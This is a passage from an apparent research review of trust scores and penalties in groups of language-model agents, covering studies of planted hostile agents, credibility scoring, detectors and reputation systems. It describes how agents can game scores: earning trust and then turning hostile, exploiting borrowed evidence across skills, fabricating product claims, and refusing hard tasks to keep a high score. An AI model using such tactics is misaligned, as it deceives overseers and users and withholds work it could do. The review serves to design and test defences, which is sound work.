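An agent can also keep its identity and misbehave only as often as its score allows. How many faults it can get away with depends on the scoring rule. The table assumes that an agent loses its tasks if its score drops below 0.8. The first two columns of figures show how many faults in a row would cause this after 100 or 1,000 good results. The last column shows the highest regular rate of faults the agent could sustain indefinitely after 100 good results.

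| Rule | After 100 good results | After 1,000 good results | Sustainable rate of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 25 | 250 | 1 task in 5 |
| Beta with a half-life of 10 tasks | 3 | 3 | 1 task in 8 |
| Moving average, a = 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 1 task in 7 |
| Asymmetric beta, factor of 10 | 3 | 25 | 1 task in 41 |

Forgetting old results stops an agent from building up a long good record and then using it to cheat many times in a row, but does little against an agent that cheats on every eighth task. Giving faults more weight cuts steady cheating to one task in 41, but an agent with 1,000 good results can still cheat many times in a row.

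A rule that combines both features resists both kinds of misconduct, but it is severe. With a half-life of 10 tasks and faults counted 10 times as heavily as successes, one fault lowers a spotless agent's score from 1 to 0.58. An honest agent that errs by chance on 5 per cent of its tasks would repeatedly lose work. Keeping a fast-moving score alongside a slow one, as suggested earlier, may work better.

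Neither score helps if the agent behaves well on small tasks and cheats once on a very large one. The defence is to keep the value of any single task below what the operator would lose by cheating on it. TRAVOS assumes that agents never change, so it has no protection against changes in behaviour. Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unsafe in many cases.

### Carrying a good record from one skill to another

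Separate scores for different skills stop an agent from using good work at one task to gain trust for another. They also spread the evidence thinly, because an agent may have done only a few tasks of each kind. Xia and Wang therefore studied scores that borrow some evidence from related skills. For a target skill with n results averaging o, and a related skill with n′ results averaging o′, the score is

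score = (n × o + β × n′ × o′) / (n + β × n′)

With β at 0 the scores are fully separate, and with β at 1 the two skills share one score.

Borrowing evidence from other skills helps only if agents' performance differs widely between skills, results for each skill are scarce, and performance in one skill helps predict performance in another. In a simulation of 12 agents and four skills, with one result per agent in each skill, the agent chosen with borrowed evidence fell short of the best available agent by an average of 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.176 for fully separate scores. Separate scores do just as well when evidence is plentiful, and a single score is enough when agents are alike.

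To see whether choosing agents by app helps, Xia and Wang also compared published results for 14 agents on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. Choosing the best agent for each app would have given an average score of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for the best agent overall. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain was only 0.01.

Even these gains may be overestimates. The same results were used to choose the agents and to measure their performance, so the gain could not have been negative, and some of it must be luck. Gains were larger, at 0.06 to 0.09, when Xia and Wang split the 168 tasks by difficulty. They attribute this to weaker links between the skills, but splitting the tasks also leaves fewer results per agent in each group, which gives luck more influence.

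Borrowing opens the way to an attack. Suppose an agent has a perfect record with a note-taking app and has never used the phone app. With n at 0, the formula becomes

score = (β × n′ × 1) / (β × n′) = 1

β and n′ cancel, so one perfect note-taking task gives an agent a perfect score for phone tasks. In the AppWorld data, this let an agent with no ability in phone tasks win all of them. The attacker's gain, measured as the resulting shortfall from the best agent, rose from 0 to 0.9357. Neither limiting the number of note-taking results nor capping the borrowed evidence made any difference. Estimating β from the data also failed, because honest agents' results in the two skills were closely related.

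Requiring direct evidence cut the attacker's gain from 0.9357 to 0 and left the benefit for honest agents intact. Under this rule, the system borrows nothing for an agent that has no results in the target skill.

An attacker can get around the requirement by attempting one phone task and failing, but it then needs 64 perfect note-taking results to win the phone tasks again. After two or more failures, up to 64 such results were not enough, though the formula implies that 128 would be enough after two. A lucky success would help the attacker more, because one good phone result gives a score of 1. An operator whose agent succeeds one time in ten could register new identities until one of them succeeded. Requiring several direct results would make this much harder.

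The attack takes so little effort partly because the formula has no starting evidence. If every agent began with one imaginary good result and one imaginary bad result for each skill, as in the beta system, a single borrowed success at β = 0.1 would give a score of only 0.52. Reaching 0.9 would take 80 borrowed successes. Xia and Wang did not test this defence.

Requiring direct evidence of each skill also puts honest agents at a disadvantage. A research agent that is excellent at finding sources gets no credit for this when it first tries to read tables, so it is treated as a newcomer for each new skill. Supervised trial tasks would let it show that it can do the new work.

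Xia and Wang do not claim that their defence stops Sybil attacks. They treated the main app in each task as its only skill, which may hide finer differences. The real agents they studied gained little from separate scores. Their results apply only to work that a program can check. No program can decide whether a summary or a translation is good, so a system has to rely on ratings, which agents can falsify.

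## Do trust penalties make groups of AI agents more reliable?

In five experiments from 2025 and 2026, groups of language-model agents usually gave more correct answers, or blocked more attacks, when the system lowered its trust in bad agents. In all five, researchers had planted the bad agents. Lowering trust helped less, and sometimes did harm, when the judge was weak or an attacker earned a good score first. On some tasks, a plain majority vote worked better.

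### Dividing a team's result among its members

Often a group learns only whether its final answer was good. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, turn that one result into a separate score for each agent. Every agent starts at 0.5. After each question, a judge gives the final answer a reward r between −1 and 1, the system estimates how much each agent contributed, and then:

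new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × r)

The constant η sets the size of the step. On the next question, the agents' answers count according to their scores.

If the agents work separately, each agent's contribution is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in the team's reward when that agent joins, taken over every possible order in which the agents could join one at a time. Suppose A answers correctly, B and C give the same wrong answer, and the majority decides. A correct team answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and a tie or no answer 0. A's value is then 2/3, and B and C get −5/6 each. The values add up to −1, the team's actual reward.

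The printed formula wrongly multiplies B's negative contribution by the negative reward r, which gives a positive number. With η at 0.1, B and C rise from 0.5 to 0.542, while A, the only agent that was right, falls to 0.467. Leaving out r would fix this, because a Shapley value already includes the reward. A would then rise to 0.533, and B and C would fall to 0.458.

If the agents talk to one another, removing one changes what the others write, so the system would have to rerun the discussion for every possible subset of the team to measure each agent's contribution. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead have a judge model, GPT-4o mini, read the conversation and assign each agent a share of the contribution, with the shares adding up to 1. In one of their examples, the team answered C when the correct answer was B, and the reward was −1. The last column uses η = 0.1.

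| Agent | Share | Score before | Score after | Score by the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.484 | 0.494 | 0.484 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.361 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.403 | 0.395 | 0.387 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.456 | 0.447 | 0.438 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.504 |

The reported scores closely fit a different rule, which compares each share with an equal split among the N agents:

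new score = old score × [1 + η × (share − 1/N) × r]

Under this rule, an agent with an average share neither gains nor loses, however badly the team does. An agent that had no part in a failure gains, which protects honest agents that were outvoted but also rewards idle ones. The scores therefore depend on the judge's assessment. In one of the paper's two examples, Agent 5 argued throughout for C, which became the team's wrong answer, yet it kept the highest score in the team. In the other, the agent that supported the wrong final answer throughout also lost nothing.

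Even so, the scores helped. The main tests used teams of five small models, three of which were told to insert subtle errors. The baseline was the same coordinating model without access to the scores. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 65 to 75.5 per cent for teams of Qwen2.5 7B agents, and from 23 to 43 per cent for chains of Llama 3.2 3B agents. Most of the other gains were between 5 and 20 points, although Mistral 7B chains lost 7 points on open-ended research questions.

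Majority voting still beat the scores on GSM8K, even though three of the five agents were hostile. The hostile agents sometimes switched to the correct answer during the discussion, so they were weaker opponents than three consistently hostile agents would have been.

The Qwen teams' accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54 per cent when Llama 3.2 3B replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge. GPT-4o mini failed as a judge on programming tasks, often approving faulty code even though it had a reference solution and tests. On a sample of 50 problems, the group with scores solved 12 or 16 per cent, depending on how the agents were linked, while a single Llama agent solved 32 per cent before talking to the others. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that giving such tasks directly to a stronger judge might be more effective. They do not report how often honest agents were wrongly penalised.

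### Excluding suspects at once or gradually

A system can also ignore suspect agents altogether. *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) proposes a design in which each protected agent uses a small detector model to score every message in a debate. After each round, the agent blacklists the k agents with the lowest scores and ignores them for the rest of the debate. The detector was trained on more than 100,000 pairs of good and bad answers, labelled with the help of known correct answers, which it doesn't have in use.

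In the tests, eight agents, three of them hostile, debated for three rounds on questions in subjects such as medicine, mathematics and general knowledge. The hostile agents used six methods of attack, and the detector had trained on three of them. Under an attack that relied on persuasion, the group's accuracy rose from 70 per cent in the first round to 90 per cent in the third. Under AutoInject, which the detector had not trained on, it rose from 74 to 86 per cent. Without an attack, accuracy was 97 to 98 per cent.

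Detection rates in the detailed results are 86 to 92 per cent, depending on the question set, compared with the figure of close to 100 per cent within two rounds in the abstract. Between 8 and 13 per cent of honest agents were classified as hostile. If these errors are independent, a group with five honest agents has a 34 to 50 per cent chance of losing at least one to misclassification.

The fixed quota is also a problem, because some agent always has the lowest score. If all eight agents are honest, the rule still excludes at least k of them. The market-report group would lose a quarter of its members in the first round even if k were 1. The published error rates come from groups with three hostile agents, so they don't measure the effect of excluding agents from an all-honest group.

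DynaTrust gives bad results extra weight when scoring agents' trust, and excludes an agent only when its trust falls below 0.3. Li and colleagues compared it with a rule that isolates an agent after one failed check. The agents wrote computer programs, and some (the paper doesn't specify how many) turned hostile when they met a trigger. There was one attack for every five ordinary tasks. Auditing models supplied the evidence about the agents' behavior. The table gives percentages, averaged over four agent frameworks and five language models.

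| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85.4 | – |
| Immediate isolation | 94.8 | 66.5 | 15.3 |
| DynaTrust | 92.4 | 84.9 | 2.2 |

In a workload of 100 attacks and 500 ordinary tasks, immediate isolation would block two or three more attacks than DynaTrust but complete 92 fewer tasks, or about 38 fewer for each extra attack blocked. That loss may be reasonable if a successful attack empties a bank account, but it is far too large if the worst outcome is a faulty draft.

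Gradual penalties can also be slow to take effect. In a case study of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the hostile agent attacked as early as turn 7, but its score didn't fall below the threshold until turn 69. DynaTrust can block an individual instruction without removing the agent that sent it, so the attacks before turn 69 didn't necessarily succeed. They would all have succeeded in a system that relied on the score alone.

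### An attacker that earns trust first

The harm is greatest when agents rely heavily on a score that an attacker has learned to exploit. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) studied groups of four to eight agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. One agent insisted on a wrong answer. The system's owner tested all the agents on questions with known answers and showed a trust weight beside each agent's messages. The agents had instructions to follow the answer with the most trust behind it, even if a simple majority favored another.

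The warm-up version set each agent's weight to the square of its accuracy on ten test questions and then kept it fixed. An agent with eight correct answers received 0.64. A second version started every agent at 0.5 and updated the weights on a random fifth of the questions. A third combined the warm-up with these updates.

The table shows how often the attacker turned an honest agent's correct answer into a wrong one, in per cent. The last column gives the average across the five models.

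| Attacker and trust weights | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile from the start, no weights | 49 | 22 | 19 | 9 | 10 | 22 |
| Hostile from the start, updates only | 35 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 12 |
| Hostile from the start, warm-up only | 21 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Honest during warm-up, then frozen weights | 78 | 61 | 83 | 95 | 46 | 73 |
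| Honest during warm-up, then updates | 36 | 8 | 35 | 15 | 17 | 22 |

The warm-up reduced successful attacks by about two-thirds when the attacker misbehaved from the start, but frozen weights more than tripled them when the attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and then turned hostile. Such an attacker gets a weight of 1, while an honest agent that makes two mistakes gets 0.64, so the system directs the other agents to trust the attacker more.

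Updates repaired most of this damage, but only brought the average back to 22 per cent, the same as for a group without weights. Two of the models ended up better protected than without weights, and three ended up worse. Abedini and colleagues call this a worst case because the attacker knew which questions belonged to the warm-up. The scorer also had an unusual advantage, because every change in trust was based on a known answer.

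These figures cover only questions that all the honest agents answered correctly when no attacker was present, so they can't show how much the weights harm honest agents. If only one honest agent has the right answer and its low weight leads the group to ignore it, the figures leave that question out. The main results include no other figure for this harm.

### Scoring without the correct answer

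Most working systems have to update scores without access to the correct answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, designed a scoring method for this. It rates each answer by its agreement with the others, and it groups agents that run on the same model so that their votes don't count as independent evidence. A small language model also assesses whether the answer seems correct, and another model checks for signs of manipulation. MiniRep combines these findings with each agent's record and selects seven of ten agents to decide the result.

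Three of the ten agents were hostile in the attack tests. The researchers tried seven attacks, four mixtures of strong and weak models, and four choices of which agents to corrupt. They compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including majority voting, the beta score and EigenTrust. Each pair of columns shows the averages for MiniRep and the best alternative, in per cent.

| Task | No attack: MiniRep | No attack: best alternative | Attack: MiniRep | Attack: best alternative |
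|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 66.75 | 59.25 | 61.95 | 54.37 |
| Programming | 77.75 | 79.50 | 78.15 | 77.92 |
| Emotions in text, all labels right | 21.75 | 21.50 | 21.16 | 19.59 |
| Emotions in text, partial credit | 34.42 | 36.42 | 33.94 | 34.87 |

MiniRep's gain in mathematics is large but has little to do with hostile agents, since it led by 7.5 points without an attack and by 7.6 points with one. It seems to be better at choosing good answers in general, perhaps because its small verifying model is useful for mathematics. Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared whole methods and note that they did not isolate the effect of the reputation scores.

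The tests without attackers also give an idea of how much MiniRep reduces an honest group's performance. It was 1.75 points worse than a majority vote at programming and 2 points worse at emotions when partial answers counted. It always selects seven agents, so in such a group it leaves out three honest ones on every task, though it can choose them again on the next.

In mathematics, MiniRep beat every alternative in 84 of 112 attack conditions. Every condition used the same 100 problems, so the results provide less evidence than 112 separate sets of problems would. A score near 65 per cent on 100 problems has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. In the programming tests, the group scored slightly higher under attack than without it, so differences of a fraction of a point mean very little.

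MiniRep held up against attackers that first built a good record. In eight programming tests with such attackers, it beat the best alternative five times, by 1 to 3 points, tied twice and lost once. Its check on the current answer can reduce an agent's influence immediately, however good the agent's record is.

### Screening messages

The simplest alternative to a penalty is to check each message and block the bad ones, without changing any agent's score. In the market-report example, a program that compared every figure with the source would stop the false 40 per cent before the summariser read it. This would work even if it was the researcher's first mistake, whereas a penalty would come too late for that report.

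Suppose a check has an 80 per cent chance of detecting each false message from a hostile agent, independently of the others. The table shows how many get through on average if the system blocks each detected message, excludes the agent after the third detection, or does both.

| False messages the agent tries to send | Screening only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
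| 20 | 4 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 20 | 3.75 | 0.75 |

Screening works far better against a first offence, but the penalty works better from about 19 messages on, or sooner if the check is poor. If the check detects only 20 per cent of false messages, screening lets 80 out of 100 through, while excluding the agent after three detected faults lets 15 through. Neither helps if the check always misses that kind of fault.

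False alarms also have different consequences under screening and exclusion. If the check wrongly flags 2 per cent of an honest agent's messages, screening delays or blocks only those messages. Exclusion after three alarms would remove the agent after 150 messages on average, unless the system let old alarms expire.

Li and colleagues tested parts of DynaTrust separately, which allows a rough comparison between checking with and without a trust record. The results below are percentages averaged over their 20 combinations of framework and model.

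| Version | Attacks blocked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check by one small model | 7 | 1.3 |
| Vote by a jury of agents | 41 | 14.9 |
| Everything except changing trust scores | 80 | 6.6 |
| Complete DynaTrust | 92 | 2.4 |

Changing the trust scores added 12 percentage points to the share of attacks blocked and removed nearly two-thirds of the false alarms. This is better evidence for a trust record than a comparison with no defence, because most of the system stayed the same. The rest of the system still stopped 80 per cent of attacks without the changes in trust scores. The poor result for the quick check is weak evidence about screening in general, because DynaTrust uses that check mainly to decide which instructions need a closer look.

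### Changing who hears whom

An agent's position can give it great influence, whatever its score. Abedini and colleagues calculated this influence with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how opinions spread. In the model, an agent's opinion in each round is a mixture of its first opinion, its current one and those of its neighbours. They fitted the model to the agents' discussions, and it explained 85 to 98 per cent of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs, depending on the language model and task.

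Let N be the number of agents, w the trust weight that honest agents give the attacker, and ψ the pull of other agents' opinions compared with an honest agent's own first opinion. If the attacker never changes its mind, its share of the group's final average opinion is

attacker at the centre of a star: 1/N + (N − 1) × ψ/N

everyone connected to everyone: 1/N + w × (N − 1) × ψ / [N × (1 − ψ × (1 − w))]

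With six agents, ψ at 0.5 and w at 0.2, the attacker's share is 58 per cent at the centre of a star and 31 per cent in a fully connected group. Lowering w to 0.05 reduces the share to 21 per cent in the connected group but leaves it at 58 per cent in the star. The outer agents in a star hear only from the centre, and trust weights in the model matter only in comparison with other neighbours. (Real agents might still discount a central agent if they can see that its weight is low.)

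The experiments without trust weights followed the same pattern. Attacks succeeded 65 per cent of the time when the attacker was at the centre of a star network, 33 per cent in a fully connected group, and 24 per cent when the attacker was at the edge of a star. A designer can therefore halve the attack success rate by giving agents a second source of information, even before any agent has made an error. Adding honest agents generally helped too, but did not fully offset a central attacker's advantage.

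A designer could also compute each agent's influence and remove the links that give any one agent too much. Against an attacker with a spotless record, this should work better than a penalty because it doesn't require finding the agent at fault. But influence isn't evidence of bad conduct, and an honest coordinator may need most of its links to do its job. A penalty is the better choice if two agents hold the same position in the network and one is repeatedly wrong.

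Before a system can cut links to suspected agents, it has to identify them. G-Safeguard identifies them by looking for anomalies in the pattern of messages. In Feng and Pan's tests, it classified 68 to 73 per cent of agents correctly, compared with 86 to 92 per cent for their own detector, though their detector had trained on half of the attacks.

### Fixed limits on what an agent may do

A limit on permissions works without a trust score or an accusation against the agent. If an agent may make five payments a day of up to £100 each, it can lose at most £500 a day, whether it is new, trusted or under an attacker's control. If the system raised the limit to £1,000 per payment for trusted agents, it could lose up to £5,000 a day to an attacker that had earned its trust.

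Fixed limits are most useful when a single act can do lasting harm. They should work better than a penalty against a first offence or an attacker who first behaves well for a long time. They are less suitable for work whose value depends on large transactions, because they restrict honest agents as much as dishonest ones. They also don't prevent false statements, since the researcher needs no special permission to write 40 instead of 4. A limit could, however, stop the writer from publishing without approval. None of the five experiments tested fixed limits, and Feng and Pan did not study the agents' use of tools.

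### Known answers, planted faults and short runs

The conditions of the experiments determine how far their results apply elsewhere.

| Experiment | Hostile agents | Known answers used for scoring? | Length | Measured harm to honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Mostly 3 of 5 | For programming, at least | 100 questions in the main comparisons | No error rate |
| Feng and Pan | 3 of 8 | Only to train the detector | 3 rounds per debate | 8–13% of honest agents misclassified |
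| Li and colleagues | Not stated | No, auditing models | 100 turns in the case study | 2.2% of ordinary tasks flagged |
| Abedini and colleagues | 1 of 4 to 8 | Yes, for every change in trust | 10 rounds per question, 100 questions per data set | No figure in the main results |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | 3 of 10 | No | 100 tasks per data set | Slightly lower group scores on some tasks |

Scoring is much easier when the correct answers are known, but outside the laboratory this is realistic only for an occasional test. The experiments without known answers used other models as judges, and Ebrahimi and colleagues' results show that a lot can depend on the choice of judge.

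The planted agents were also unusually common. In a group of three hostile agents and five honest ones, if a detector flags 88 per cent of hostile agents and 10 per cent of honest ones, about one in six flagged agents is honest. If only 10 agents in 1,000 were hostile, as in the earlier example of blocking at the first alarm, more than nine in ten flagged agents would be honest.

Ordinary mistakes are a better guide to everyday reliability than sabotage by agents instructed to cause it. Honest agents made ordinary mistakes in all the experiments, but only MiniRep's results without attackers clearly show the effect of scoring on these mistakes alone. With scoring, groups did much better in mathematics, about the same on one measure of emotion recognition, and slightly worse on the other measure and in programming.

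The short runs did not test recovery after a wrongful exclusion. SentinelNet cannot readmit an excluded agent within a debate, and DynaTrust replaces an excluded agent with a fresh copy. Neither experiment measured how long the group went without an honest agent's good work after wrongly excluding it. A run of a hundred tasks is also too short to expose an attacker that waits a thousand tasks before acting.

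The main results of the five studies also don't show what happens when only the size or cap of a penalty changes. Li and colleagues tried many settings for DynaTrust but report results only for the ones they chose. The closest test is their comparison with immediate isolation, which replaced a gradual penalty with a total one but also removed the agents' chance to offset a fault with good work. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between the 15.3 and 2.2 per cent rates of wrongly flagged tasks was due to the size of the penalty.

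## Do penalties change how AI agents behave?

Lowering an AI agent's trust score doesn't by itself change how the agent behaves. A language model's output depends on its training and the text it receives, so a score that affects neither won't improve the agent's next report. Others may rely on the agent less, which helps, but the penalty can't work as a sanction if it doesn't reach anyone who could change the agent's behavior.

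A penalty could change how agents behave in three ways. The system can show an agent its score, in its prompt or in a memory it reads. The operator can respond to the score by rewriting the agent's instructions, retraining the model or replacing it. Or agents can copy the strategies that earn the most, so that good conduct spreads if it earns more than bad conduct. Of the four experiments below, two showed agents their own standing and one was designed to model the spread of strategies. None included an operator who retrained an agent after a penalty.

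### Merchants that see their own rating

Yang and colleagues, who designed the CARP penalty for online sellers, also tested whether it made the sellers more honest. Each seller agent had information about some of its product's true features, and any feature it added that the product lacked counted as fabrication.

Instructing sellers to be honest did little. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added were still false. The researchers then tried six wordings, including a polite request, a strict ban and a checklist. Only a warning that false claims lead to complaints and a penalty made a large difference, and only on some models. When the prompt also included an instruction to win at all costs, the warning reduced fabrication to 43 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini, but left it at 72 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and 81 per cent for Gemma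 3 27B.

These prompts put strong pressure on sellers to lie. In one, the seller's only objective was to beat competitors. Another included a warning that any missing feature would lose the sale and ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could easily apply to the honesty instruction. The figures therefore show how often sellers lie under conflicting instructions, and sellers may lie much less often without that pressure.

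The main test ran for six rounds in markets of 30 merchants. The prompt told merchants that their sales depended on a star rating, which they saw every round, but not that false claims would lower it. After a merchant's rating fell, a program added a short note, called SPARC, to the merchant's prompt. The note said that the merchant's last change was hurting it and ended with "Reverse that specific change this round." In a version with memory, the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run and told the merchant not to bring the change back.

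For comparison, some merchants kept a high rating however much they lied. Others received a placebo, a note of similar length that asked them to review the organisation and wording of their listings. The placebo appeared in the same rounds as the SPARC note had for the same merchant. The table shows the results for the version with memory.

| Did lying lower the rating? | Added text | Fabrication |
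|---|---|---|
| No | None | Starting point |
| No | Placebo | Within 4 points of the starting point |
| Yes | Placebo | About the same as with the placebo and no penalty |
| Yes | SPARC note | 17 to 62 points lower than with the placebo and no penalty |

Fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, the two models that lied most, and settled at 16 and 20 per cent. It fell by 17 and 34 points for the other two models. Without memory, merchants went back to inventing features once their rating had recovered.

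### The penalty or the note?

Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants restrained themselves out of self-interest. That is hard to reconcile with the third row of the table, where merchants also lost stars and sales when they lied but kept lying at almost the same rate. Only the SPARC note made a difference, and it is an instruction. It contains nothing about honesty, but when most of the added features are false, a merchant that undoes its last change will mostly remove false ones.

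The experiment had no group that received the SPARC note without a penalty, so it is unclear whether the real loss of sales added anything to the note's effect. If the note works equally well without a penalty, a platform could send it whenever complaints rise and leave the rating alone.

The merchants' stated reasons don't settle the matter either. Under the penalty with the SPARC note, the merchants blamed a fall in rating or sales on a claim they had added in 62 to 80 per cent of their explanations. They almost never did so when lying carried no penalty. But they had just read in the note that their own change was to blame, so they may have been repeating it. When the prompt instead included an explanation every round of how false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, the merchants made the same connection in 27 to 69 per cent of their explanations. Yet fabrication stayed near 50 per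 cent, and the explanation worked less well than an order to undo something.

The penalty was still useful because it identified merchants that needed the note without anyone having to know which claims were false, and it cut the sales of those that kept lying. But if mistaken complaints lower an honest merchant's rating, that merchant will receive a note telling it to withdraw a claim that may be true.

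Another test suggests that these models are poor at judging how much they can lie without being penalised. The researchers told merchants about the deadband, but not its exact size, and advised them to lie little enough to stay inside it. A perfect strategist could have done so with very little fabrication. The models went over the limit. Between 47 and 77 per cent of the features they added were false, and their ratings collapsed. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable ones may judge the limit better.

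### Reputation and the collapse of cooperation

Reputation had a much larger effect in an experiment reported in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025). In the system it tested, RepuNet, agents describe one another and rate one another from −1 to 1 after each encounter. They also rate themselves, gossip about others, and decide whom to stay in contact with.

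Twenty agents on GPT-4o mini played three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, it earned nothing and the other earned 5. In the second game, agents acted as residents and chose whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, one agent invested money with another, which could honour or break their agreement on how to split the proceeds. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

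| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Reputation without gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip without reputation | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

The researchers instructed ten agents to put their own interests first and ten to be altruistic, but did not dictate their moves. If all 20 count equally in the overall rates, neither group simply followed its instructions. With neither reputation nor gossip, the overall cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma was 9 per cent, so the altruists cooperated in at most 18 per cent of their moves. With the full system, the selfish agents cooperated in at least 86 per cent of theirs.

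The RepuNet experiment is the best evidence among the four that reputation can change what agents do, but it is weaker evidence for penalties. In RepuNet, agents repeatedly rate their own trustworthiness and willingness to help, which may encourage cooperation even if nobody else sees the ratings. Agents can also drop bad partners, so a selfish agent may cooperate to avoid isolation. Ren and colleagues removed all the reputations at once and never tested self-rating and partner choice separately. The strong correlation they report between reputation and cooperation would appear even if reputation had no effect, because agents base their ratings on how others behaved.

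About 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy game was positive, so the system may have worked mostly by directing agents towards good partners rather than by lowering anybody's standing.

### Do honest strategies spread?

If agents copy whatever earns the most, a penalty can work without any agent reflecting on its score. *Ev-Trust* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market for services based on this idea. Customers choose providers by trust score and pay trusted ones more. Each provider can deliver good work, deliver poor work, cheat or refuse the job.

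The theory borrows an equation from evolutionary biology in which a strategy spreads at a rate that depends on how much better it pays than the alternative. With x as the share of honest providers and U as the advantage of honesty over fraud:

rate of change of x = x × (1 − x) × U

U = α × r × d − (c − f)

Here c is the cost of good work, f is the cost of fraud including any penalty, r is the payment to a trusted provider, d is how much trust raises a provider's chance of selection, and α is the weight given to future business. In a logged example, good work costs $5, fraud costs $2 and the payment is $15. If trust raises the chance of selection by 40 percentage points, honesty spreads when α is above 0.5. If noisy trust scores reduce that increase to 10 points, α must exceed 2.

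Wang and colleagues also argue that any market with some honest agents will end up entirely honest. Their proof assumes that honesty always has a higher payoff than fraud, but in their own numerical analysis its payoff is no higher when 19 per cent of providers and 24 per cent of customers are honest.

The simulation began with 100 agents on GPT-5 Nano. Over 100 rounds, the share of good work rose from 79 to 98 per cent. It rose from 78 to 85 per cent under an adapted version of EigenTrust, and from 57 to 59 per cent under an adapted beta score. The beta version started 22 points behind, so its final figure is weak evidence about the method.

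The agents' prompts dictated much of their behaviour. Fraudulent providers had instructions to ignore the question and write absurd fiction. In the logs, an honest provider and a fraudulent one had the same expected earnings of $27.78 for good work, $20.83 for poor work and $17.58 for fraud. The honest one gave sensible advice on managing time, while the fraudulent one answered a question about professional communication with a recipe for carbonara, although it could expect to earn more from an honest answer.

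The published procedure removes any agent that has been inactive for more than five rounds and keeps adding new agents of random types, but it has no step in which one provider copies another. Fraudulent providers stayed in the market for 34 rounds on average, compared with 96 for honest ones. The market could therefore have improved because fraudulent providers left, even if none of them became honest. A company would get the same effect by replacing agents with low scores.

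Some cheating providers appear to have changed their behaviour. Malicious and random providers took part in 34 per cent of all interactions, yet the share of bad work averaged only about 11 per cent. If both figures come from the same runs, these providers must often have done good work or refused jobs. Some of this behaviour was scripted, though, because fraudulent providers were instructed to begin honestly and cheat later.

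### Knowing whom to trust

A trust score may not be enough even to change which agents the others listen to. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate over a series of 20 projects, where each deal needed four of the five votes. One agent had a secret goal of making every negotiation fail. Each of the others kept private trust scores that carried over from one project to the next.

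By the fifth project, between 82.5 and 100 per cent of the honest agents' assessments gave the saboteur the lowest score. Yet scores alone did not significantly raise the number of deals. Results improved only when the prompt also explained how to use trust when proposing and voting, and mainly for one of the two models in the main tests. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal. Where the scores were real, they were beta scores. "One tough" means that one of the four honest agents had instructions to bargain hard, and "two tough" means that two did.

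| Condition | Grok 4.1 Fast, one tough | Grok 4.1 Fast, two tough | Gemini 2.5 Flash, one tough | Gemini 2.5 Flash, two tough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 47.0 |
| Scores only | 35.5 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| Scores and guidance | 68.5 | 50.5 | 46.0 | 50.5 |
| Guidance, every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0 | 36.5 | 31.0 | 41.5 |
| Guidance, random scores | 55.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 |

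The last two rows suggest that the guidance worked only with real scores. To check whether it had merely produced better scores, the researchers gave Grok agents the guidance along with scores that earlier agents had formed without it. The rate of deals with one tough bargainer still rose from 35.5 to 66 per cent, so the earlier scores already contained the information the agents needed.

Many talks failed because a tough bargainer rejected an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one. The saboteur rejected it too, and two rejections were enough to block a deal. The tough bargainer usually distrusted the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8 per cent of such cases that its own vote would therefore decide the outcome.

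Agents also distrusted innocent peers. When Gemini agents scored one another against a fixed list of criteria, only 27 to 30 per cent of their votes on distrusted proposers were about the saboteur. Most of the rest were about honest agents that bargained hard.

The study can't show whether a low score improves an agent's behavior, because the scores were private and the saboteur's instructions never changed. But like the merchant experiment, it suggests that models make poor use of a score on its own. Designers who want agents to act on trust scores should tell the agents how to use them, as Abedini and colleagues did when they instructed agents to follow the most trusted answer.

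### Refusing difficult work

If a penalty does change behaviour, the change may be unwelcome. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents might accept only simple tasks. Suppose a research agent succeeds at 98 per cent of easy tasks and 70 per cent of hard ones. If it does equal numbers of both, its success rate is 84 per cent. If it refuses every hard task, the rate rises to 98 per cent, but the group gets less from it.

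An operator who always keeps the agents with the highest scores will gradually favour those that refuse the most, even if the agents don't understand that refusing protects their scores.
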